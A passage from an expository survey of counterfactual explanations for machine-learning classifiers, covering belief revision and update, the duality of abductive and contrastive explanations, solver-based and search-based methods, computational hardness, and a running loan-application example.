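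- The third person believes everything that the other two believe, including both conditionals. On the supposition, they must therefore believe that it is raining in Uppsala, that it is snowing in Lund, and that at least one of these isn't happening.

The third person's beliefs and the supposition are each consistent, so a reasonable revision should not end in a contradiction. Gärdenfors concluded that we must give up either the Ramsey rule or Preservation.

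Update doesn't satisfy Preservation. The person who knows only about the rain considers two worlds possible, one with snow in Lund and one without. The world without snow already fits the supposition. From the world with both rain and snow, the nearest worlds that fit are "rain only" and "snow only", since removing either the rain or the snow is enough. The resulting pool contains both, so this person gives up the belief about the rain and never accepts the first conditional. The other two people end up with the same pool, and nobody reaches a contradiction. According to Bonanno, Grahne concluded that Gärdenfors's theorem applies only to revision.

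Lindström keeps both the Ramsey rule and Preservation, and rejects the step where the third person adopts the conditionals. On this view, a conditional expresses different propositions for people with different beliefs. Suppose I accept "if there is a storm tomorrow, the old oak will still stand", and then learn that the oak has termites. I may drop the conditional without dropping any belief about the facts. In Grahne's logic this can't happen, because ruling out worlds never makes K imply fewer conditionals. If I hadn't ruled out termites, some of the worlds I considered possible contained an infested oak that a storm would bring down, so my beliefs never implied the conditional. This standard is stricter than ordinary speech, but it suits a program that should report only what its data establish.

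In *Conditional Logics of Belief Change*, Friedman and Halpern avoid the theorem in another way. They separate statements about the world from conditionals about how beliefs would change, and let people learn only statements about the world.

The dispute is less puzzling if revision and update apply to different kinds of conditional. In a footnote, Lindström compares the indicative "if the butler didn't do it, then the gardener did" with the counterfactual "if the butler hadn't done it, then the gardener would have". A detective who has narrowed the suspects to these two should accept the first sentence but may have no reason to accept the second. Revision suits the first kind of conditional, and update the second. The philosopher Franz Berto defended this division in a 2025 talk, *Counterfactual Supposition*, where he called the counterfactual kind of change "Katsuno-Grahne-Mendelzon" revision.

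### What changes from Ginsberg's method

Ginsberg's method removes statements only when they conflict with the premise. The statement "exactly one of the book and the magazine is on the floor" doesn't conflict with the premise "the book is on the floor", so the method would keep the statement and conclude that the magazine isn't on the floor. That conclusion is correct for the photograph but not for the robot or the counterfactual. Grahne's update, like Winslett's alternative, works on worlds, so the phrasing of the entries doesn't affect the result.

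Grahne's logic also has an axiom like Rational Monotonicity, which failed for Ginsberg. Friedman and Halpern note that Grahne used his axiom to describe orderings that rank all worlds. As with Ginsberg's worlds, counting the changed facts satisfies the axiom, but Winslett's measure may not. The two measures give the same answer about the book and the magazine.

The choice of ordering remains a problem, especially when some facts depend on others. Herzig discusses Ginsberg's example of a light that is on when its two switches match. With both switches up, moving the first one down should turn the light off. But if the wiring is fixed, either the light goes off, or the second switch also moves down and the light stays on. Each outcome changes one fact besides the first switch's position, so neither world is nearer, and an update doesn't establish that the light would be off. That conclusion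 requires the information that the light depends on the switches and that the switches don't depend on each other.

For a classifier, part of this information is built in. If the switch positions are the features and the light is the decision, a program can measure distance over the features alone and then compute the decision. Moving the first switch leaves the second where it was and turns the light off. The difficulty returns when one feature depends on another, as savings depend on income.

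### Complete and incomplete applications

Grahne wrote about knowledge bases, but the definition of update also applies to learned classifiers if each possible world is an instance. A complete application then leaves exactly one world possible, so update has no results from different worlds to combine. In this case, the conditions Bonanno uses to distinguish revision from update become identical, and revision and update give the same result for a given ordering. Ana's application is complete, so her counterfactual explanations don't depend on which of them we use.

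They can differ when data are missing. Suppose another applicant at Ana's bank has no guarantor, and a credit agency reports that he meets exactly one of the other two conditions, sufficient income and low debts, but doesn't say which. The bank rejects him either way. Would it have approved him if his income had been sufficient?

| What the file leaves possible | After revision with "sufficient income" | After update with "sufficient income" |
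|---|---|---|
| sufficient income, high debts | unchanged: reject | unchanged: reject |
| insufficient income, low debts | ruled out | sufficient income, low debts: approve |

Under revision, the answer is "no", because if his income was sufficient, his debts must have been the problem. This conclusion is right if an old payslip shows that the agency had his income on record as sufficient all along, but it is bad advice for someone wondering whether to look for a better-paid job. Under update, the question stays open, because a higher income would help if income was the condition he failed. Update also identifies the changes that would work whichever condition he failed, namely finding a guarantor or having both a sufficient income and low debts.

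If the bank can estimate how likely each possibility is, it can also estimate the applicant's chance of approval under a counterfactual. Berto argues that the probabilistic counterpart of update is imaging, Lewis's procedure of moving each world's probability to the nearest world where the supposition holds. If there is a 70% chance that the applicant's income was insufficient, imaging on a sufficient income moves that 70% to the world where he has both a sufficient income and low debts, which gives him a 70% chance of approval. Ordinary conditional probability, which corresponds to revision, discards the 70% and makes rejection certain.

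Checking every possibility can take a lot of work, since each missing yes-or-no feature can double the number of instances, and ten missing features can leave 1,024.

The payslip and the better-paid job also show that the difference between revision and update depends partly on how the file describes the world. In *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems Part II*, Friedman and Halpern point out that "the block is on the table" can change from true to false, but adding a time, as in "at time 0 the block is on the table", fixes whether it is true. If the bank dates its entries, the payslip adds information about income in March, and a new job adds a separate entry for June. Friedman and Halpern show that when statements are dated this way, update comes very close to satisfying the rules for revision, failing only the requirement that the ordering rank all the possibilities.

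## Exact logical computation of the smallest changes that alter a decision

Explaining why a classifier rejected a complete application requires a measure of distance between instances and a way to find the nearest ones that the classifier approves. McCarthy (1990), in *Counterfactuals for the Practical Man*, suggested a measure that suits application forms. It applies when the possible worlds form a Cartesian product, the set of all combinations of values for a fixed list of coordinates. Changing one coordinate and keeping the others fixed then gives a meaning to sentences that begin "If x were 5". McCarthy regarded this as a special case of Stalnaker's and Lewis's theory, with the distance between two worlds equal to the number of coordinates on which they differ. He never finished the draft, and the section on this idea contains only a heading.

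The eight rows of the loan table cover every combination of three yes-or-no features. Programs can now compute minimal changes to such inputs exactly, with a proof that no part of the change would be enough to alter the decision. They treat the classifier as a set of logical formulas, much as Ginsberg treated a circuit. This works for ensembles of decision trees and for small neural networks, but it usually requires access to the model itself, not only its decisions.

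### Ginsberg's construction applied to a loan

Ginsberg did not apply his method of diagnosing circuits to learned classifiers, but it finds Ana's explanations without modification. The knowledge base contains the bank's rule and three entries from her form:

- The bank approves an applicant exactly when she has a guarantor, or has both a sufficient income and low debts.
- Ana's income is insufficient.
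- Ana's debts are not low.
- Ana has no guarantor.

We protect the rule and add the premise "the bank approves Ana". The rule and the three entries together imply rejection, so we must give up at least one entry. Ginsberg's method finds the largest sets of entries that can stay, meaning sets to which no further entry can be added without a contradiction. One such set keeps the entries about income and debts, and the rule then implies that Ana has a guarantor. The other keeps only the entry about the guarantor, and the rule then implies that her income is sufficient and her debts are low. The entries given up, {guarantor} and {income, debts}, are her two counterfactual explanations.

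Two choices that troubled Ginsberg are easier here. The first was which statements to protect, and a question about this bank's classifier already holds the bank's rule fixed. The second was how to divide the facts into entries, which affected his results. Here each feature on the form is one entry, but whoever designs the form still has to choose the features. If the bank recorded income and debts as a single feature, "can afford the repayments", each of Ana's explanations would consist of one change.

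### How "why" and "why not" explanations determine each other

Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* that the answers to "Why did the bank not approve Ana?" and the answers to "Why did the bank reject Ana?" determine each other. Let v be an instance that the classifier κ assigns to class c.

- An abductive explanation (AXp) is a set A of features such that κ(x) = c for *every* instance x that agrees with v on all the features in A. No proper subset of A has this property.
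- A contrastive explanation (CXp) is a set B of features such that κ(x) ≠ c for *some* instance x that agrees with v on all the features outside B. No proper subset of B has this property.

An AXp is a set of features whose values guarantee the decision however the other features vary, and a CXp is a set of features that is enough to change the decision while the others stay fixed. The table lists both for Ana at her own bank and at the second bank from the earlier comparison, which requires a guarantor and either the higher income or the lower debts.

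| | First bank | Second bank |
|---|---|---|
| AXps (why rejected) | {income, guarantor}, {debts, guarantor} | {guarantor}, {income, debts} |
| CXps (why not approved) | {guarantor}, {income, debts} | {income, guarantor}, {debts, guarantor} |

The same four sets appear in both columns with their roles exchanged. This is possible because, as Ignatiev and colleagues proved, the AXps are the minimal hitting sets of the CXps, and vice versa. A hitting set of a collection of sets shares at least one member with each of them, and it is minimal if no member can be removed without losing that property. At the first bank, the CXps are {guarantor} and {income, debts}, so a minimal hitting set must contain the guarantor and one of the other two features. The AXps are therefore {guarantor, income} and {guarantor, debts}.

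If fixing a set of features at Ana's values guarantees rejection, any change that gets her approved must alter one of them, so the set overlaps every CXp. Conversely, suppose a set overlaps every CXp. Any approved application differs from Ana's on every feature of some CXp, and so on at least one feature in the set. Keeping the set fixed therefore guarantees rejection. The sets that guarantee rejection are thus the hitting sets of the CXps, and the minimal ones are the AXps. A similar argument shows that the CXps are the minimal hitting sets of the AXps.

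A feature that can change the decision by itself, like the guarantor at the first bank, therefore belongs to every AXp. But the theorem applies only when a change to any other decision counts, not when the change must lead to a particular one. If the bank could also refer applications to a human, a set of features that overlaps every change leading to approval would guarantee only that the bank does not approve Ana, since it might refer her instead of rejecting her.

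Ignatiev and colleagues took the theorem from Raymond Reiter's paper on fault diagnosis, *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (1987). Reiter's theory starts with conflicts, which are sets of components that cannot all be working, given what the device does. The possible diagnoses are the minimal hitting sets of the conflicts. In the case of Ginsberg's adder where both outputs were wrong, X1 and X2 form one conflict. A1, A2 and O1 form another, because those three would have kept the carry off if they had all worked. Choosing one gate from each conflict gives the six pairs that Ginsberg's method returns. For a classifier, "this feature keeps its value" replaces "this gate works", so an AXp corresponds to a conflict and a CXp to a diagnosis.

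Ignatiev and colleagues cite Reiter but not Ginsberg, so the similarity between CXps and Ginsberg's construction is not evidence that one came from the other.

### Fewest changes and no unnecessary changes

A counterfactual with no unnecessary changes may still have more changes than another counterfactual, as with Ginsberg's sets of suspect gates. Bertossi (2020), in *Declarative Approaches to Counterfactual Explanations for Classification*, calls a counterfactual an s-explanation if it has no unnecessary changes, and a c-explanation if no other counterfactual changes fewer features. Every c-explanation is also an s-explanation. Both of Ana's counterfactuals are s-explanations, but only "a guarantor" is a c-explanation. A CXp only has to avoid unnecessary changes, so a program that returns one CXp may miss a counterfactual with fewer changes.

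Bertossi also uses these sets to score individual features. A feature's responsibility is 1 divided by the number of changes in the smallest s-explanation that includes it. At the first bank, the guarantor scores 1, and income and debts score 1/2 each. At the second bank, all three score 1/2. These scores differ between the two banks, unlike the Shapley scores. But Ana still can't work out what to do from them, because the three features score equally at the second bank even though she needs a guarantor there.

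### Encoding, solving and listing

Nobody can find CXps by inspection when a classifier has dozens of features. Programs use a solver, which takes a set of formulas and either finds values that make them all true or proves that there are none. The procedure has four steps:

1. Write the classifier as formulas. In a decision tree, each path from the root to a leaf becomes a rule. In a common type of neural network, each unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise (a ReLU unit). The encoding adds a yes-or-no variable for which of the two cases applies, and the rest is linear arithmetic.
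2. Add the requirement that the decision be different. This requirement and the classifier are "hard" and have to hold. The instance's feature values are "soft", so the solver may drop them.
3. Find one CXp. Go through the features one at a time and check whether a different decision is still possible if this feature keeps its value. If so, fix it. If not, leave it free. The features that are free at the end form a CXp.
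4. Exclude that CXp and all larger sets that contain it, and repeat until the solver proves that no others exist.

For Ana, suppose the program checks income first, then debts, then the guarantor. Approval is still possible with her income fixed, and with her income and debts both fixed, but not with all three fixed, so the result is {guarantor}. If the program checks the guarantor first, the result is {income, debts}. The order therefore acts as a preference about which facts to keep, like those Ginsberg left to the user.

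In research on inconsistent formulas, a minimal correction subset is a set of soft formulas whose removal restores consistency, with none removed unnecessarily. A minimal unsatisfiable subset is a set of soft formulas that contradicts the hard ones, with none included unnecessarily. Ignatiev and colleagues showed that CXps are minimal correction subsets and AXps are minimal unsatisfiable subsets, so existing algorithms for finding these subsets can also compute explanations.

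Boumazouza, Cheikh-Alili and colleagues (2022), in *A Symbolic Approach for Counterfactual Explanations*, also compute counterfactuals as minimal correction subsets, and they don't cite Ginsberg either. They tested the method on artificial naive Bayes classifiers, which combine evidence from each feature separately. They first compiled each classifier into a decision diagram, a compact relative of a decision tree, and then wrote one clause to exclude each path that leads to rejection. This encoding, which they deliberately kept simple by adding no new variables, was the bottleneck. Writing the clauses took about a millisecond on average with 5 features, four minutes with 20, and nearly four days with 25, which produced about 685,000 clauses. Each classifier has to be encoded only once. With 25 features, an instance then had 364 counterfactuals on average, and listing them took under two minutes.

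A full list of CXps can show what a model relies on. Ignatiev and colleagues trained an ensemble of decision trees to distinguish real handwritten digits from computer-generated ones. Standard importance scores highlighted pixels all over the image, including some at the edges, for no obvious reason. The CXps of a real "6" showed that changing a single edge pixel was enough to make the model classify the image as fake. The program that generated the fakes sometimes left gray pixels near the edges, which real digits rarely have, and the model had learned to use them to identify fakes.

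Bertossi's method uses answer-set programming, in which a person writes rules and a general-purpose solver finds every solution that satisfies them. One rule changes another feature of the application as long as the current version is rejected. A second rule stops the process when the decision switches, and a third forbids a return to the original application. These rules alone allow unnecessary changes. For example, the program might raise Ana's income without changing the bank's decision and then add a guarantor, even if the guarantor alone would have been enough. Bertossi therefore adds a penalty for each difference from the original application, which leaves only the solutions with the fewest changes. It is also easy to add other conditions, such as that an applicant's age cannot decrease.

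### From sets of features to conditionals

A CXp identifies which features to change but not their new values. For yes-or-no features, the new values are obvious because each feature has only one other value. But if income is an amount of money, the CXp {income} means only that some other income would change the decision.

*A Unified Logical Framework for Explanations in Classifier Systems* (Liu and Lorini, 2021) connects CXps to Lewis's conditionals for classifiers with yes-or-no features. In its logic, the nearest instances are those that agree with the original on the most features, which is also McCarthy's measure. The paper proves that every CXp yields a true conditional, namely that the decision would have been different if all the features in the CXp had had the opposite values. The converse fails because a true conditional can mention unnecessary changes. For example, the first bank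 would have approved Ana if she had had a guarantor and a higher income, but {income, guarantor} is not a CXp.

Liu and Lorini call a decision biased if changing only protected features, such as gender, could alter it, and they prove that this happens exactly when some CXp contains only protected features. In their example, a bank lends to people who have a job and are either male or property owners, and it rejects Alice, who has a job but rents her home. Her gender is a CXp by itself, so the decision is biased. Property ownership is another CXp, because owning property would also get her the loan. An explanation that mentioned only property would therefore be correct but would conceal the bias.

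A counterfactual explanation may also depend on some features staying the same. Suppose another applicant at Ana's bank has a sufficient income, high debts and no guarantor. Paying off the debts would get this applicant the loan, but only if the income remained sufficient. In *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) use explanations that state which features to change, their new values, and which other features must keep their present values. To compute one, a program finds a CXp and a changed instance that receives the new decision. It then finds an AXp for the new decision that contains all the changed features. The researchers prove that such an AXp always exists. The remaining features in this AXp are the ones to keep. For the applicant with high debts, the AXp is {income, debts}, so the advice is to lower the debts and keep the income the same.

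These conditions also prevent correct explanations from canceling each other out, as happened with the light with two matching switches. The explanations become "flip the first switch and leave the second alone" and "flip the second and leave the first alone", so no one can follow both.

The 2026 experiments covered 3,755 inputs from 21 datasets. They also tested a type of explanation that lists every nearest instance with a different decision, which is closer to Lewis's definition. For ensembles of decision trees, the program had not completed this list after five minutes for 428 inputs. Where it finished, the list had a median of 19 entries and a maximum of 17,697. Computing a single explanation with its conditions took a median of half a second.

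How many instances such an explanation covers depends on the model. For the tree ensembles, an average of 58% of the features could take any value without affecting the new decision. For the neural networks, this was only 22%, even after the program had chosen new values that gave the features more freedom, and 12% of the explanations applied to only one instance. The exact method makes no unnecessary changes, but it doesn't always make the fewest possible. DiCE, an approximate search program, changed fewer features for about 13% of the inputs to the tree ensembles and 20% of those to the networks.

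Some counterfactual explanations change a sequence of actions. In *Counterfactual Explanations as Plans*, Belle (2025) starts from a plan with a certain outcome and looks for the nearest workable plan with the opposite outcome. For example, a robot picks up a sturdy object and drops it, and the object doesn't break. It would have broken if the robot had cooled it rapidly before dropping it, since rapid cooling makes objects fragile. This work returns counterfactuals to planning, Ginsberg's first use for them. Measuring nearness is again a problem, because one of Belle's measures compares how many steps two plans have and how many properties of the world their actions involve, so two plans with no action in common can be at distance zero.

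### How hard the computation is

Researchers usually measure the difficulty of finding the smallest change by how long a program takes to determine whether any change of at most a given size would alter the decision. For some models, a program can do this quickly, in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. A perceptron compares a weighted sum of the features with a threshold, so the program can change the most influential features first. For a decision tree, the program can check each leaf with the desired decision and count the features that would have to change to reach it.

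For neural networks with ReLU units, the problem is NP-complete. A proposed change is easy to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. Barceló and colleagues proved the NP-completeness result in 2020, according to *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026), which collects the known results. Combining models for which the problem is easy can produce a model for which it is hard. The problem is NP-complete for a group of perceptrons that vote, and at least as hard for ensembles that add up the scores of many decision trees.

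Even checking a finished explanation can be hard. Amgoud and Cooper show that, for classifiers given as logical formulas, checking some kinds of counterfactual takes time proportional to the number of features, while checking others requires ruling out every possible counterexample.

Wachter and colleagues' formula adds the error in reaching the requested output to the size of the change. Artelt and colleagues prove that, unless all NP-complete problems have fast solutions, no fast method can guarantee a total within any fixed factor of the minimum, or even within a factor that grows exponentially with the size of the model. This holds for neural networks with one hidden layer, ensembles of trees and nearest-neighbor models, all with yes-or-no inputs. The proofs encode logical puzzles in the models, so reaching the requested output can require solving a puzzle.

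A bank is usually in a better position because it already has approved applicants on file. Copying all of Ben's answers onto Ana's form takes three changes, and at least one is necessary, so this crude method makes at most three times as many changes as needed. With 60 features the factor could be 60, which is a poor guarantee but far better than an exponential one. Artelt and colleagues stress that a hardness result doesn't make explanations useless in practice, and that most such results don't cover continuous features. They suggest accepting reasonably good counterfactuals in many applications. Where the law or the stakes require the best one, they argue that some types of classifier may be unsuitable.

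Worst-case difficulty is also a poor guide to typical difficulty. Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, points out that solvers routinely decide formulas with millions of variables and tens of millions of clauses, although the general problem is NP-complete. The models in the 2026 experiments were far smaller, with 7 to 60 features. The ensembles had 50 trees per class, each at most four levels deep, and needed up to about 103,000 clauses. The neural networks had 273 to 1,121 parameters. On a laptop, Ignatiev and colleagues obtained an explanation for every input, in an average of 2.1 seconds for the ensembles and 0.3 seconds for the networks. Many credit models are roughly this size, but networks that process images or text have millions or billions of parameters.

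Most of these methods also need the model's internal rules or weights, because the solver works on formulas that describe them. Liu and Lorini call the classifiers they treat "white box" for this reason. Bertossi's program is an exception, since it can send each altered application to an outside model and use only the decision that comes back. But without the formulas, it can't rule out many changes at once. If nothing is known about a model with 60 yes-or-no features except the decisions it returns, proving that no change to six or fewer features would alter a decision requires trying every such change, which takes about 56 million queries.

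Knowing one general fact about the model can greatly reduce the computation needed. Ana's bank uses a monotonic classifier, meaning that an improvement never hurts an applicant. To find out whether approval is still possible with some features fixed, we can set all the others to their best values and submit that one application. Three queries are enough to find one of Ana's CXps, although Artelt and colleagues note that listing all the CXps of a monotonic classifier is hard in general. Without such knowledge, a program that can only submit queries usually has to search approximately, without proving that its answer is minimal.

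## Searching for the nearest changed input with queries or gradients

An approximate search tries changed versions of an input and moves toward those that bring the classifier closer to changing its decision. Two articles established this approach for explaining classifiers. *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications* (Martens and Provost, 2014) describes a search for words to remove from a document, and Wachter and colleagues' 2017 proposal also covers numerical features such as income. Later methods differ mainly in how they measure the size of a change and how much access to the model they need.

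### Which words to remove from a web page

Advertisers don't want their ads to appear on pornographic pages, so advertising companies use classifiers to detect such pages. If a classifier blocks a page, the company may have to tell customers why. Martens and Provost look for CXps in which the features are the words on the page and the only possible change is to remove a word.

Trying every combination of words is impractical, so the search follows the classifier's score:

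1. Remove each word by itself and record the new score. If the class changes, that word is an explanation.
2. Take the combination whose removal has lowered the score most so far, and try adding each of the remaining words to it.
3. Record every combination that changes the class, and skip larger combinations that contain it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a fixed number of rounds.

For a linear classifier, which adds up a weighted contribution from each word, the first explanation found is as short as possible because the search always removes the words that contribute most. For other classifiers, a shorter explanation may exist. Martens and Provost looked for shorter ones by exchanging words in the finished explanations. This took up to two hours per explanation and shortened fewer than 1% of them, each by one word.

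In a test on classifiers trained with 25,706 web pages and a vocabulary of 73,730 words, the search explained 84% of the decisions of a linear classifier and 82% of those of a nonlinear one, using at most 30 words per explanation. The shortest explanations averaged 15 words for the linear classifier and 11 for the nonlinear one. Finding a first explanation took about 3 seconds for the linear classifier and almost 3 minutes for the nonlinear one, which took longer to score each altered page. Some pages had no explanation because they contained so many suspicious words that removing 30 did not change the classification.

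A general list of the linear classifier's most important words would have been much less useful. Even the 2,000 words with the largest weights did not contain an explanation for half of the pages tested. Individual explanations also surprised the researchers. For example, "welcome" counted as evidence of adult content because many adult sites open with a page that welcomes visitors and asks them to confirm their age. Some of the classifier's apparent errors were pages that people had mislabeled.

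Wachter and colleagues pointed out that this search can't add words or adjust a quantity such as income. It also does little to explain why a page is classified as harmless, since the reason is usually that the page lacks suspicious words.

### Balancing the decision against the size of the change

Wachter and colleagues turned the search into the problem of minimizing a single formula. If x is the original instance, x′ a changed version, f(x′) the model's score for it and y′ the score we want, the formula is:

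*λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)*

The first term measures how far the score is from the target, and the second measures the size of the change. λ sets how much the first term counts relative to the second. The program starts from a random x′ and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that reduces the total fastest. It finds that direction from the gradient, which measures how steeply the total rises or falls as each feature changes. Neural network software uses the same method to adjust a model's weights on fixed data, so it can also run this search, which keeps the weights fixed and adjusts x′ instead.

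Suppose a bank subtracts twice an applicant's debt from her income, both in thousands of dollars, and approves her if the result is at least 20. An applicant with an income of 24 and a debt of 8 scores 8, so she is 12 points short. Suppose also that d is the sum of the absolute changes. Reducing debt is then the cheapest way to gain points, because each thousand dollars of debt counts double. If she cuts her debt by c, the formula becomes λ(12 − 2c)² + c. Setting its slope to zero shows that the best c leaves her 1/(4λ) points short:

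| Weight λ | Recommended debt reduction | New score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0 | 8 |
| 0.1 | 4.75 | 17.5 |
| 1 | 5.875 | 19.75 |
| 10 | 5.9875 | 19.975 |

With the smallest weight λ, the program recommends no change, because any change would increase the distance from the original input by more than it reduced the weighted error in the score. Wachter and colleagues therefore raise λ in stages until the score is close enough to the target. But no finite λ brings this applicant's score all the way to 20, and a score of 19.975 still means rejection. A program should check the actual decision before it recommends a change, or aim slightly above the threshold.

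The search can also get stuck at a point where every small step makes the total worse, even though a better solution exists farther away. Wachter and colleagues start from several random points and keep the best result, which helps but doesn't guarantee finding the best solution. If a model returns only "approve" or "reject", or its score changes in jumps as a decision tree's does, the gradient is zero almost everywhere and can't guide the search.

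### How the distance determines the advice

The plain absolute distance treats a thousand dollars of income and a thousand dollars of debt as equally large changes. Wachter and colleagues prefer to divide the change in each feature by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD). To calculate the MAD, we find the median value in the data, measure how far each person's value is from it, and take the median of those distances. The distance is then:

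*d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ*

Suppose the MAD is 10 for income and 3 for debt. The table compares three changes that would each bring the applicant's score to exactly 20. Euclidean distance is straight-line distance.

| Change | Absolute distance | Distance scaled by MAD | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut debt by 6 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Raise income by 12 | 12 | 1.2 | 12 |
| Raise income by 2.4 and cut debt by 4.8 | 7.2 | 1.84 | 5.37 |

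The bank's rule is the same in all three cases, but the first distance favors cutting debt, the second favors raising income, and the third favors doing some of each. Absolute distances tend to put the whole change into the feature that helps most per unit of distance. Euclidean distance squares each change before adding them up, so two moderate changes give a smaller distance than one large one.

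Scaling by the MAD makes the answer independent of units, so it doesn't matter whether the bank records debt in dollars or cents. But the MAD measures how much people differ from one another, which may have little to do with how hard it is for one person to change. And if more than half of the people have the same value for a feature, as might happen with guarantors, the MAD is zero and the formula divides by zero.

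Wachter and colleagues showed how the choice of distance measure affects the results, using a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade-point average and entrance exam score. For each of five students, they asked what would have to change for the predicted grade to be average. With unscaled Euclidean distance, the program changed grade-point averages drastically, because they have a much smaller numerical range than exam scores. One student's average went from 2.7 to 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at 4, and another's became negative. The program also returned meaningless values for race, such as 0.3, although the data contain only 0 for "white" and 1 for "black". The researchers fixed the race values by running the search once with each permitted value and keeping the nearer result.

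With distances scaled by MAD, the program left the grade-point averages unchanged. It changed only the exam score for the three white students, but for the two Black students it also changed race to "white", so the network's predictions for those two depended on race. Race may have mattered for the other three too, just as Alice's gender mattered to her bank even if her explanation mentioned only property.

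The second test used a network that estimates diabetes risk from eight features for women of Pima (Native American) heritage. The program searched for changes that would bring a woman's risk score to 0.5, staying within the range of values in the training data. The article reports results for three women. The program changed only the insulin level for two of them, and both insulin and glucose for the third. Both tests illustrate the method on a handful of people, so they don't establish how often it succeeds.

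### Searching with queries alone

Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Classification for Comparison-based Interpretability in Machine Learning*, assume much less access. Their method, Growing Spheres, needs no gradients, scores or training data, only the class that the model assigns to each input it receives. With all features scaled to the same range, it works outward from the instance x:

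1. Draw many random points within a small distance of x and submit them to the model. If any of them gets a different class, halve the distance and draw again, until none does.
2. Draw points in a thin shell just outside this distance, then in the next shell out, and so on until a point gets a different class.
3. Starting from the nearest such point, return the feature that changed least to its original value. If the class still differs from that of x, do the same with the next smallest change. When a reset would restore the original class, undo it and stop.

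(The published pseudocode skips the first shell in step 2, which is where the different class must be if step 1 has just halved the distance.)

For the loan applicant, the first approved points appear close to the Euclidean solution, an income 2.4 higher and a debt 4.8 lower. Step 3 then resets the income, which is the smaller change. This gives a score of 17.6 and a rejection, so the program restores the higher income and recommends both changes. Cutting debt by 6 would have been enough on its own, but step 3 can only cancel changes, not enlarge the remaining ones. It also stops at the first reset that fails, so it may leave in an unnecessary change that a later reset would have removed.

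Random sampling also becomes less efficient as the number of features grows. Laugel and colleagues tested the method on images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels. With that many dimensions, almost every random direction is nearly perpendicular to the shortest path to the boundary. The first points found on the other side can therefore be several times as far away as the boundary.

In another test, a model used 58 features to predict whether a news article would be shared more than 1,400 times. The model would have classified one article, about the White House looking for programmers, as popular if two features describing the popularity of its links and keywords had been higher. Of 11,893 articles, 80% needed changes to nine features or fewer, and none needed more than 17. The explanations were short, but these figures don't show how close they came to the shortest possible.

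Laugel and colleagues note that the problem resembles inverse classification, which Mannino and Koushik addressed with a genetic algorithm in 2000. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of changed inputs, discards the worst, and creates new ones by combining and randomly altering the rest. It can handle yes-or-no features and needs no gradients, but it may require many queries and gives no proof that its answer is the best.

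### Searching the branches of many trees

Gradients are no help with ensembles of decision trees, but someone who has the trees can search their branches. Parmentier and Vidal (2021), in *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles*, describe the search as a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. The variables record whether the changed input goes left or right at each level of each tree. The constraints require that:

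- the input follows one complete path through every tree;
- all the paths fit the same feature values, so one tree cannot assume an income below 30 while another assumes one above 40;
- the desired class gets the most votes.

The solver looks for the solution with the smallest distance. It rules out a whole group of branch choices once it can show that none of them would beat the best solution found so far. When no groups remain, the best solution found is provably the nearest.

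Parmentier and Vidal compared their program, OCEAN, with feature tweaking, an approximate method that looks for alternative paths in each tree. They tested 20 instances from each of eight datasets, using forests of 100 trees. On six of the datasets, feature tweaking recommended changes that were on average 1.4 to 31.7 times as large as necessary. At a factor of 10, an applicant who needs another $1,000 of income would hear that she needs another $10,000. Feature tweaking found no counterfactuals on the other two datasets. OCEAN was also faster, taking 0.5 to 3 seconds per explanation.

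*Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (Khouna, Emine and colleagues, 2026) reduces the problem further. If the trees test income only at 20, 30 and 45, they treat incomes of 31 and 44 identically, so a solver needs to consider only four ranges of income. For forests whose trees give each class a fractional score, the resulting program, CPCF, took a median of 1.4 to 11.6 seconds on ten datasets, while OCEAN took 5.8 to 62 seconds. These times are longer than in the 2021 paper partly because they include setting up the problem. Without the setup, CPCF and OCEAN were about equally fast. When each tree cast a single whole vote, a solver that uses only yes-or-no variables was faster than either.

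Khouna and colleagues add that approximate methods may make larger errors for some people than for others. One applicant may get advice close to the minimum change needed while another is told to do far more than necessary, and neither can tell which she received.

### Several counterfactuals at once

An applicant who can't raise her income may be able to reduce her debt, so a set of counterfactuals may be more useful to her than the nearest one. Laugel, Jeyasothy and colleagues (2023) give a more general reason for offering several in *Achieving Diversity in Counterfactual Explanations*. A good counterfactual should be close, change few features and meet other requirements, but these goals conflict. If a method returns only one, its result reflects a single trade-off between them, usually chosen without information about what the user needs.

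Wachter and colleagues suggested keeping the different results that come from different random starting points. However, nothing prevents these from being near copies of each other. DiCE, which Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019) introduced in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, searches for the whole set together and rewards variety. *Evaluating counterfactual explanations using Pearl's counterfactual method* (2023) gives the quantity it minimizes, which in words is:

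*average prediction error + λ₁ × average distance from x − λ₂ × diversity*

The program measures diversity by calculating the similarity of each pair of counterfactuals as 1/(1 + distance), putting the results in a matrix, and taking its determinant. For two counterfactuals with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s², which is zero when they are identical and approaches one as they move apart. *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025) uses nearly the same calculation.

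With distances scaled by MAD, "cut debt by 6" and "raise income by 12" are 3.2 apart, with similarity 0.24 and diversity 0.94. "Cut debt by 6" and "cut debt by 6.3" are only 0.1 apart, and their diversity is 0.17. DiCE can therefore improve its objective much more by replacing one of the second pair. Increasing λ₂ gives diversity more weight, but the counterfactuals may then be farther from the applicant's actual situation.

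The search does not always find a full set of counterfactuals that receive the requested decision. Mothilal and Tan report that between 96% and 100% of DiCE's counterfactuals received it on three datasets about income and credit. On hospital triage data, the figure ranged from 99% down to 68% across five settings.

### One summary for many people

A bank or regulator may want to know what would change the decisions for a whole group. In 2020, Rawal and Lakkaraju introduced Actionable Recourse Summaries (AReS), which are short lists of rules. Each rule contains a group, a condition its members currently meet, and a recommended change. For example, one rule might be that self-employed applicants with debts above $8,000 should reduce them to below $2,000.

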